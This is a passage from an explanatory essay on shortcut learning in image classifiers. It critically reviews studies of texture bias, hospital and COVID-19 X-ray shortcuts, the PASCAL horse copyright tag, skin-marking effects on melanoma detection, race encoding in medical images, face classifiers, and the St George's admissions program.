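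Texture differs from the snow or the coloured ink because real elephants have elephant skin, so the correlation holds almost anywhere someone might use the classifier. Relying on texture is a shortcut only for drawings, silhouettes or pictures with unusual surfaces.

For some years, many researchers accepted that such networks were biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and criticise the test on three grounds. The texture in the mixed pictures included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on small icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have influenced them to answer by shape.

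Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of cue at a time instead of putting two conflicting cues in one picture. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% with the 6 by 6 grid, so the weakness again came mostly from training.

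The comparison is uneven because, by the study's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in the pictures, while the finer shuffling removed over 80% of the shape. Most of the pictures were also chosen because a ResNet-50 was already very confident about them. The results are good evidence that these networks use local shape heavily, but weaker evidence that texture matters little. The earlier result may still be right about what happens when the two cues conflict, since a network can rely on texture over shape in that case and still do fairly well when some of the texture is removed.

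### Large models

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, often billions of them from the web, and can then sort pictures into categories described in words. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 of these models without any further training. One of their tests, UrbanCars, uses artificial pictures in which a car appears on a city or country background beside a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must classify the car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. It is expected to do worst when the car's surroundings are misleading.

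Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Large models therefore vary widely in how much they rely on such cues, and ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how a particular model will do. The number of parameters, or adjustable weights, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The amount of training data correlated better with worst-group accuracy, at 0.41. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on their worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone. That claim is too strong because the models also differed in design, but filtered data also tended to help in their more closely matched comparisons.

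The worst-group score doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because a model that called nearly every car a city car would do very badly on some groups even if it ignored the background. A cleaner measure would compare the model's answers for the same car on both backgrounds. Sarridis and colleagues also planted the cues only in the test pictures, so their results don't show how these models would respond to a cue planted in training.

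*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a test built from false cues that nobody planted. The researchers collected mistakes that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had made on questions about real pictures. They kept those that people and models judged to come from a spurious correlation, and checked them with artificial variants of the pictures. This produced 124 kinds of false cue and 1,364 multiple-choice questions. The best of 15 models got 37.1% right, and training on artificial examples raised performance to 78.4%. The scores are low partly because the questions were built from a leading model's errors, and they don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The models tested were available by mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

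An even simpler test is to remove the picture. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues in which vision-language models answered questions about diagrams better than chance without seeing the diagrams. The wording must have given away some of the answers, so a good score on those questions would not prove that a model had read the diagram.

### Whether explanation tools find the cue

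Henderson and Rothe offered their Picasso software as a way to catch the mistake in the tank story. In their demonstration, the network's answer depended on the tank's treads and not on the sky. A saliency map, which shows how strongly the answer responds to a small change in each pixel, was brightest mostly on the tank. But the network was a standard one that they had no reason to think was faulty, so the demonstration doesn't show that Picasso would find a false cue.

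It might well have missed the simplest version of the army's problem. The brightness rule from the worked example answers "tank" when a photograph's mean brightness is below 120, and cloudy photographs average 90. Covering one twenty-fifth of the picture can change the mean by at most about 10 points, so the answer remains "tank" wherever the cover goes. Covering the sky would have no visible effect, just as in the Picasso demonstration, even though the sky was much of what the network was measuring. The demonstration's result for the treads is therefore more informative than its result for the sky.

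Planted cues let researchers test tools that explain a model's predictions, because they know what a correct explanation would show. Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained some models to rely on a cue and others not to. For the tag on hand X-rays, they compared four kinds of heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for models that relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for models that ignored it, so they tended to mark the tag whether or not the model was using it. None of the four kinds of heatmap reliably revealed the blur.

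They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw a classifier that relied on a planted cue, but weren't warned that it might. Those who saw only its answers gave it a median rating of 4. With any of the three explanation tools, the median was 3, so the tools made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. When the researchers warned people about possible false cues, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how much a named concept, such as stripes, influences the answers, so someone has to think of the concept first.

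The students in the husky experiment did much better, but they had an easier task. Snow is hard to miss, all of them had studied machine learning, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. They also saw pictures in which the snow had caused a mistake. Someone checking a model for a cue they haven't thought of may have no such pictures.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation tools may be able to detect unknown cues after all. It scores tools by comparing their explanations of models that rely on a false cue with their explanations of models that don't. This can show that an explanation contains useful information, but a person checking a finished system usually has no second model to compare it with.

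## Checks of finished systems: marks, tags and hospitals in the image

Researchers have also looked for false cues in classifiers that, unlike the husky classifier, were built for real use, or in close copies of them. An external test measures how much accuracy a classifier loses on images from elsewhere, but doesn't explain the loss. A heatmap can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, but Adebayo and colleagues found that it may also mark a cue the classifier ignores. To determine whether the classifier uses a suspected cue, researchers can add the cue to an image or remove it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

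### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, for their paper *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained versions on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They then tested each version on new patients from the same source and from elsewhere, including a group of hospitals in Indiana. They used 158,323 X-rays in total.

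They measured performance by AUC, here the chance that an X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5, so only the part above 0.5 is worth anything. The last column below is the share of that part which survived the move, or

$$\frac{\text{AUC elsewhere} - 0.5}{\text{AUC at home} - 0.5}.$$

| Trained at | AUC at home | Tested elsewhere | AUC elsewhere | Share kept |
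|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 78% |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | 90% |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | 72% |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | 85% |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | 73% |

All of these networks did worse on X-rays from hospitals they weren't trained on, but they still did much better than chance. The two smallest drops, both in Indiana, were not statistically significant, but the Indiana collection had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real drop.

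The network trained at both places has the best score in the table and the most misleading one. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Suppose that a rule ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b),$$

where $a$ is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ is the share of the other images that come from NIH. In the test set these are about 0.92 and 0.80, so the rule should score about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried it and got 0.861.

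The joint network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, tests in which knowing the hospital was no help. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, no worse than either. What it had learned about lungs seems to have worked fairly well there, and the points it lost were mostly those it had gained by telling the two hospitals apart.

The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which differed between hospitals. Covering the tokens would not have been enough to hide the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 regions on average. The other differences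 could come from the scanner, the image processing or the file compression.

Zech and colleagues also tested whether the pneumonia network was using the hospital as a cue, which the results above do not prove. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied. With the same rate at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 at those two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. This is the study's best evidence, because strengthening the link between hospital and disease raised the score at the two hospitals and lowered it in Indiana, as one would expect from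 a shortcut.

The problem can also arise when a hospital trains a network only on its own patients. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

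Zech and colleagues also describe a cue that an external test might miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at every hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way, but miss the patients who have just arrived and have no tube yet. An external test would probably have missed the asthma pattern too.

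### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 several groups reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. Any difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, as the weather matches the tanks in the story.

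They trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays that others had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH collection of 112,120. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the region of Valencia in Spain. The paper measures performance by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5, so the more natural reading is that the networks lost about half of their AUC above 0.5. A news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) describes this as accuracy falling by half, which makes it sound as though the networks had been reduced to guessing.

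Networks trained on the Valencia images also did badly on images from elsewhere. The researchers had expected them to do better, since the positive and negative images came from one region. But the negative images came from a single hospital and an earlier period, and these differences were apparently enough to cause the poor results.

A model can do worse on X-rays from other hospitals without having learned the wrong cue, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of the other possible causes. Simpler models lost just as much performance. So did models tested only on positive X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. This ruled out the possibility that the models did worse because the Spanish patients' X-rays showed fewer signs of the disease. Heatmaps then showed that the networks responded to the lungs, but also to side markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

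The researchers confirmed two of these cues by editing images. In one pair of X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a healthy patient, they swapped the side markers. The swap raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient by 13.85. This multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a probability of one in a million to about 50%. For the patient with COVID-19, the swap divided the odds by about 280.

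As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Their published p-values imply that no random swap lowered the positive image's odds more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual examples, so they show that the networks used the cues but don't measure how much accuracy depended on them.

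DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They found that the networks lost half of their performance in new hospitals. Some of the remaining half could come from cues that exist everywhere, such as the patient's position or sex, and their other networks could recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. But they didn't measure how much the COVID-19 detectors gained from such cues, so their conclusion is plausible but unproven.

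It is also unclear whether any patient was affected. According to the Allen School, several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors had a laboratory test for the virus and hospitals worry about liability.

Janizek had already worked on a remedy for milder cases. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained so that its predictions would not depend on whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. It did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary classifier, which suggests that relying on the beam's direction had hurt the ordinary one's performance there. Such methods fail when every positive image comes from one source and every negative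 image from another, because removing everything that reveals the source would also remove whatever reveals the diagnosis.

### Photographs from other collections

Losses of this kind predate the current generation of neural networks. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier, on six collections of photographs and tested each classifier on all six. When judging whether a picture contained a car, the classifiers scored an average of 53.4% on their own collections and 27.5% on the others.

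These percentages are average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks the pictures with cars above those without. Each test had 50 pictures with cars and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would score about 5%. By the measure used for the pneumonia networks, the car classifiers kept about 46% of their margin above chance.

Even a useless classifier would not score near zero on this measure, so it is little comfort that none of the scores fell that low. The car classifier trained on Caltech-101, a collection of tidy pictures of single objects, scored 96.9% on Caltech-101 images but only 7.5% on SUN09, a collection of whole scenes. The second score is very nearly chance. However, SUN09 is a hard test, and even a classifier trained on it scored only 28.2%. The Caltech-101 classifier also scored 42.1% on another collection, so it had learned something about cars.

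Differences in difficulty between collections can also hide losses. Two of the classifiers trained to detect people scored higher on other collections than on their own. The one trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the others, mainly because two of those were so easy. A single external test can therefore make a classifier look better or worse than it is.

Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to say which of twelve image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, where guessing would give 8%. A classifier given only cropped images of cars from five collections was right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The cars still differed between collections, as Caltech-101 mostly shows them from the side and ImageNet has a lot of racing cars.

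This is dataset bias, but not all of it led to shortcuts the way the clouds did. A classifier trained only on side views of cars may rely on the car itself and still fail on one that faces the camera. Some of the drop in accuracy also came from differences between the collections' pictures without cars, and people may have labelled the same kind of object differently.

The closest parallel to the tank story's ending is a result for COVID-19 in CT scans. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. If half of the new scans were positive, the model kept only about 16% of its margin over chance and would have been of little use to a hospital.

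### The tag on the horse pictures

An external test has to use data from a source where the cue is absent, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows about the cue. Heatmaps helped to find one such cue in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the case. Its title refers to the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but could not.

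The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher-vector classifier, not a neural network. It summarizes the small patterns of edges in a picture as a long list of statistics and takes a weighted sum of them. It computes separate statistics for different parts of the picture, so it can weight patterns in the bottom left corner separately.

The heatmaps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards from the classifier's output $f(x)$ and gives each pixel $p$ a share $R_p$ of it, such that

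$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

For some horse pictures, most of the relevance was in the bottom left corner and very little was on the horse. The corner contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one because they came from the same website, and nobody had noticed the tags when putting the collection together.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a picture of a horse, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. After they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it as a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the tag than a heatmap alone would be.

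They also tested a neural network on the same pictures. Its heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to its output. The two classifiers had nearly the same average precision for horses, 80.45% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. The held-out pictures had tags too, so the scores didn't show that the Fisher-vector classifier was relying on them.

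The network had an advantage because its makers had first trained it on the much larger ImageNet collection, which includes zebras and sorrel horses, and then only had to adapt it. So the comparison doesn't show that neural networks in general are less prone to such mistakes, and this network also relied on a false cue.

The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the border. Around an aeroplane this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the filling strongly affected its answers. The researchers had missed the problem when they looked through heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps together.

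The Fisher-vector classifier used riders and the hurdles at horse shows as cues, as well as the tag, so it would probably do fairly well at a horse show and badly in a field. Lapuschkin and colleagues go too far in predicting that it would probably fail to detect horses in the real world. Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, and a classifier that failed on all of them could not have scored 80%.

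### Ink and rulers beside moles

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with purple surgical ink before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink could mislead a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Unlike most of the classifiers above, the network was a real product. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* describes it as approved as a medical device in Europe.

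The researchers tested the network on three sets of images, each showing 130 moles or melanomas. Ink markings on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores, including for harmless moles. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reports that this significantly reduced the network's specificity, the share of harmless moles that it correctly calls harmless. The immediate effect is false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary operations.

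In 2018 a group at Stanford remarked that its skin cancer classifier seemed more likely to classify a growth as malignant if the picture included a ruler. Malignant growths in the training pictures had been more likely to have a ruler beside them. This is a first-hand report, but it is only an observation, so it is weaker evidence than the ink study.

Ink and rulers are arguably informative, because doctors don't measure or mark moles at random. A ruler is a sign that a doctor was concerned about the mole, and doctors are often right to be concerned. In a collection of ordinary clinic pictures, a classifier that used rulers could well be more accurate than one that ignored them.

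If a doctor circles a mole because it worries her, and the classifier gives the mole a high score because of the circle, she may mistake the score for a second opinion when it only reflects her own concern. The cue also doesn't help a patient who photographs a mole at home, with no ink or ruler in the image.

Adding ink to randomly chosen moles would show whether a classifier responds to ink, but not whether that response is useful. To test that, researchers would need moles that doctors had marked or left unmarked in their usual practice, a record of how worried each doctor was, and a reliable diagnosis for every mole, including those nobody removed. They could run the classifier on each picture with the ink and again with the ink edited out, then compare how well the two scores predicted melanoma among moles that had worried the doctors equally. If the score from the original pictures did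 no better, the ink would be adding no useful information beyond how worried the doctor was.

Even a large effect of ink could have either of two explanations. The classifier may have learned to treat ink as a sign of concern, or it may have seen little ink in training and mistaken it for part of the growth, since ink and many melanomas are both dark. Checking how often ink appeared beside melanomas in the training pictures would help to separate the two explanations. Either one is a reason to keep ink out of the picture.

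### Testing elsewhere since 2011

When Torralba and Efros published their comparison, they found virtually no papers that trained on one collection and tested on another. They later listed what they called "a few heroic efforts" to do so on a web page about the study. In 2018, Zech and colleagues still knew of no earlier study that had checked whether networks for reading X-rays worked on images from other hospitals. In 2020, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one set of sources and negative images from another.

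Some newer checks examine the data before anyone relies on a finished classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks, called detectives, that each respond to one property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive images in a collection from the negative ones, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut.

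Researchers found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists. They found neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. One of these, the Valencia group's BIMCV collection, had supplied the positive images for the networks DeGrave trained on data from a single region, which fell short of expectations. A collection can pass a check for sharpness and contrast even if its positive and negative images differ in where the patients' shoulders are, particularly if the negative images come from somewhere else.

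*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents software that summarises large collections of X-rays and picks out images for a person to review. According to the paper, shortcuts are a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few COVID-19 image models fit for clinical use, and adding more data does not necessarily help.

These studies show that researchers now know about the problem and have better tools for finding it. They don't show that external testing has become routine, because they don't include a count of how many developers test their systems on outside data. The evidence on large pretrained models is indirect, because the UrbanCars pictures that Sarridis and colleagues used were artificial. A hospital that wanted to use such a model on X-rays would still have to test it on X-rays, preferably both its own and another hospital's.

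## Checks of systems that classify people: skin tone, race and grooming

People who retell cases about race and machine learning often confuse three faults that need different evidence. A system may use race as a proxy, so that its answer about a disease depends partly on the patient's race. It may make more mistakes with some groups than with others, which can happen even if race is not a cue, for example when its makers trained it on few dark-skinned faces. Or it may copy the decisions of people who discriminated, in which case it is doing what its makers trained it to do. Changing only the suspected cue can show that a system uses a proxy, whereas counting mistakes by group shows only that its accuracy is unequal. To recognise copied decisions, someone has to find out where the labels came from.

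### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race. They also tried to predict race from other facts about the patients, to see whether any could explain the networks' success. The figures below are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

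| What the model was given | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection it was trained on | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Average brightness of different tissues | 0.50 |

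The chest X-ray networks did almost as well on an external test, so they can't have relied mainly on the quirks of one hospital. Gichoya and colleagues then altered the images to find where the information was. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made little difference. The networks usually did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. They still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays, and did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

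Nobody on the team could identify the cue. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work in which a histogram, which counts the pixels of each shade of grey and ignores their positions, was enough to classify race. Average brightness, the cue in the simplest tank story, was useless here, but the mix of light and dark apparently helped.

The researchers' claim that proxies don't explain the result is too strong, because they could rule out only the proxies they had measured. When they trained a network on data in which the races had equal rates of disease, its AUC was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the smaller training set may explain the low AUC, but disease may also have contributed more to the result than the other tests suggest.

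*AI can guess racial categories from heart scans* (Lee, 2025) describes a model that distinguished Black patients from white patients with up to 96% accuracy. Heatmaps offered at least a partial explanation by highlighting areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin, and image artefacts such as blur. The Black participants had a higher body-mass index than average, but Lee's team did not directly investigate whether this explained the fat.

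### Whether diagnostic networks use it

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to detect race. A network trained to detect pneumonia could also learn to detect race, but their experiments don't show that it does, or that its diagnoses depend on race. They acknowledge that they found no new disparities, yet they also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" and so produce different outcomes for different groups. They inferred this from their own result and from earlier studies in which X-ray models more often missed disease in Black patients, but both findings can be true without one causing the other.

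Lapuschkin and colleagues could edit the tag out of a horse picture because it was in one corner. Information about race is spread through the whole X-ray in a form nobody has identified, so researchers can't remove it and leave the signs of disease intact.

Researchers have looked for less direct evidence instead. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, published in 2024, concludes that disease classifiers do use demographic shortcuts. Much of its evidence is a correlation across models. Models whose internal features revealed more about patients' race, age or sex tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Training methods that removed the shortcuts closed the gaps on data like the training data, but the resulting models did not stay fair at new hospitals. The models that did best there were often those that had encoded the least demographic information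 to begin with. This is decent evidence that demographic information affects the models' diagnoses, though weaker than a test with edited images would provide.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examines 117 chest X-ray models using data from two hospitals that recorded race. Within each hospital, no model's AUC differed significantly between races, so each model ranked ill patients above healthy ones about equally well in each group. But in one hospital, 107 of the models had significantly different false alarm rates between races, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median gap of 6.

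Both results can hold at once because the model applies the same cut-off to everyone. Suppose a model gives healthy patients scores averaging 0 and ill patients scores averaging 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and flags anyone who scores above 1. It wrongly flags $1-\Phi(1)$, or about 16%, of the healthy patients. Now suppose it adds half a point to every score in another group. Within that group, ill patients still outrank healthy ones as often as before, so the AUC is still 0.92, but the model wrongly flags $1-\Phi(0.5)$, or about 31%, of the healthy patients.

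A model that used race as a simple shortcut would add something to the score of everyone in one group, which would look much like the 2026 result. But a real difference between the patients could also produce that result. If people in one group more often had another illness that resembles the finding on an X-ray, their scores would also be higher. The gap appeared even in models whose encoder (the part that turns a picture into a list of numbers) had random weights, so pretraining did not create it.

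A hospital could reduce such a gap without a better model by moving the cut-off for one group. To do this, it would have to record each patient's race and use it openly.

Other researchers try to make race harder to detect. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that image augmentation (randomly altering the training pictures) did this and also improved fairness. But a fall in race detection does not prove that the model had been using race, since the alterations may also have removed other false cues. In 2026, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* still said it was generally hard to tell whether a model exploits a racial shortcut.

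*SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit from 2026, combines 13 methods of looking for shortcuts in a model's internal features. Three of them reported a shortcut every time they were run on data that contained none. The toolkit therefore bases its result on how many methods agree. This is sensible, but several methods can agree that a model encodes race without any of them showing that the model uses race to make its predictions.

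### The faces of criminals

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang claimed that a classifier could tell criminals from other men by their faces with almost 90% accuracy. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men. The 730 of criminals came from the police, and the other 1,126 came from the web.

The source of each photograph therefore matched its label perfectly, as in the COVID-19 collections that DeGrave and colleagues examined. Any consistent difference in cameras, file compression or the occasion for the picture could have separated the two groups. To check for overfitting, Wu and Zhang assigned labels to the same photographs at random and found that their classifiers then did no better than chance. This was a reasonable check against memorising, but a classifier that had learned to recognise police photographs would also have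 passed it.

In 2017, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues proposed that the cue was a smile. In the paper's examples, the men who weren't criminals seemed to be smiling faintly and the criminals seemed to be frowning. This is only a suspicion, based mainly on a handful of published pictures. To settle the question, someone would have to photograph both groups with the same camera and under the same instructions. Even then, the labels would record whom the police had caught, so a classifier could also learn whatever had made the police suspicious.

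### Dating profiles and sexual orientation

Tomaso Poggio's version of the tank story appeared in a *New York Times* article about another face classifier. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski had trained it at Stanford on pictures from a dating website. Shown one gay and one straight man, it picked the gay man 81% of the time, and it was right for 71% of pairs of women.

According to the article quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Kosinski and Wang believed that the classifier used both fixed features, such as the shape of the nose, and grooming, such as eye make-up. The researcher Cox objected that in his own studies of dating profiles, gay people tended to post higher-quality photos. Kosinski replied that he and Wang had tried hard to exclude such influences, but he agreed that it is easier to teach a machine to see than to understand what it has seen.

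Grooming and photo quality raise different problems. If the classifier uses make-up, it is still responding to the person in the picture, and it may work on other people with similar habits. But this would weaken the claim that it detects something about the face itself, which Wang and Kosinski had linked to a theory about hormones before birth. If the classifier uses photo quality, it might fail on passport pictures, which are all taken with the same camera.

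Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues used a survey of 8,000 Americans about their habits and appearance to argue that the classifier relied on grooming and camera angle. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* remarks that no independent replication seems to have confirmed their criticisms.

John Leuner's 2019 replication supports neither side completely. He collected 20,910 new photographs, also from dating websites, and his network was right for 68% of the men and 77% of the women. Deliberately changing make-up, glasses, facial hair and head angle did not alter its answers much, which counts against the simplest version of the grooming objection. But he also trained a model on faces so blurred that little remained except brightness and colour, and it still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. A model could therefore achieve most of the network's margin over chance without detailed facial features.

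Leuner concluded that the pictures contain information about sexual orientation, but that he couldn't tell how much came from the face and how much from grooming, presentation or lifestyle. Oddly, the original classifier did better on men, while his did better on women. The two collections of pictures probably differed in ways that had little to do with facial features. Like the original study, his used dating pictures, so it does not test the photo-quality objection as standardised portraits would.

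### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) found unequal accuracy in three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The test used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The last column below comes from a follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, who tested newer versions of the programs in August 2018.

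| Company | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

These error rates prove that the programs worked much worse for darker-skinned women, but not that skin tone was the cue that misled them. The Face++ program was slightly more accurate for darker men than for lighter men. In 2018, Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM tested the idea by changing only the skin tone in photographs of faces, and concluded that it didn't drive the gap. They also cropped out the hair and found that it didn't explain the gap either. Their explanation tools pointed to the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and showed that the classifier relied heavily on lip and eye make-up as a sign of a woman.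 IBM had an interest in the answer because its own program was among those that scored poorly, but changing one property at a time was the right experiment.

IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* mentions a related finding by Buolamwini, that Amazon's facial recognition software had a far higher error rate for dark-skinned women. She and Raji had tested how well the software guessed gender, not whether it could identify people. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST found that many recognition programs wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some groups than in others.

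The error rates in *Gender Shades* are out of date. The companies replaced the tested versions within about a year. IBM announced in 2020 that it was leaving general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender prediction from its face service. Neither the old rates nor the improved ones can replace a test of a product sold in 2026.

Some newer kinds of model are also less accurate for some groups than for others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a large chest X-ray model on five public collections. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were consistently larger than those of radiologists. It also encoded much more about race than the radiologists could see, but this doesn't establish that the race information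 caused the missed diagnoses.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In 2017, Alexander Harrowell followed his version of the tank story with one about a London medical school. He wrote that the school at St Thomas' Hospital found that "theirs" had learned that its successful students were usually white. Because his previous sentence is about a neural network looking for Soviet tanks, readers will assume that "theirs" was a neural network too. He seems to have had in mind a documented case at a different hospital's medical school, where a member of staff wrote a program to imitate the school's selectors.

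Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's, began writing the program in the 1970s to save time in choosing whom to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, explains that he first analysed how the staff chose applicants. He then modified the program, and by 1979 its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selectors' grades. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The application form didn't ask about race, so the school deduced it from each applicant's surname and place of birth.

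The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced the law against discrimination, investigated after two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, complained in late 1986. According to IEEE Spectrum, the commission found that having a non-European name counted 15 points against an applicant, and being a woman counted three on average. Up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed out on an interview because of their race or sex. In February 1988, a minister told the British Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

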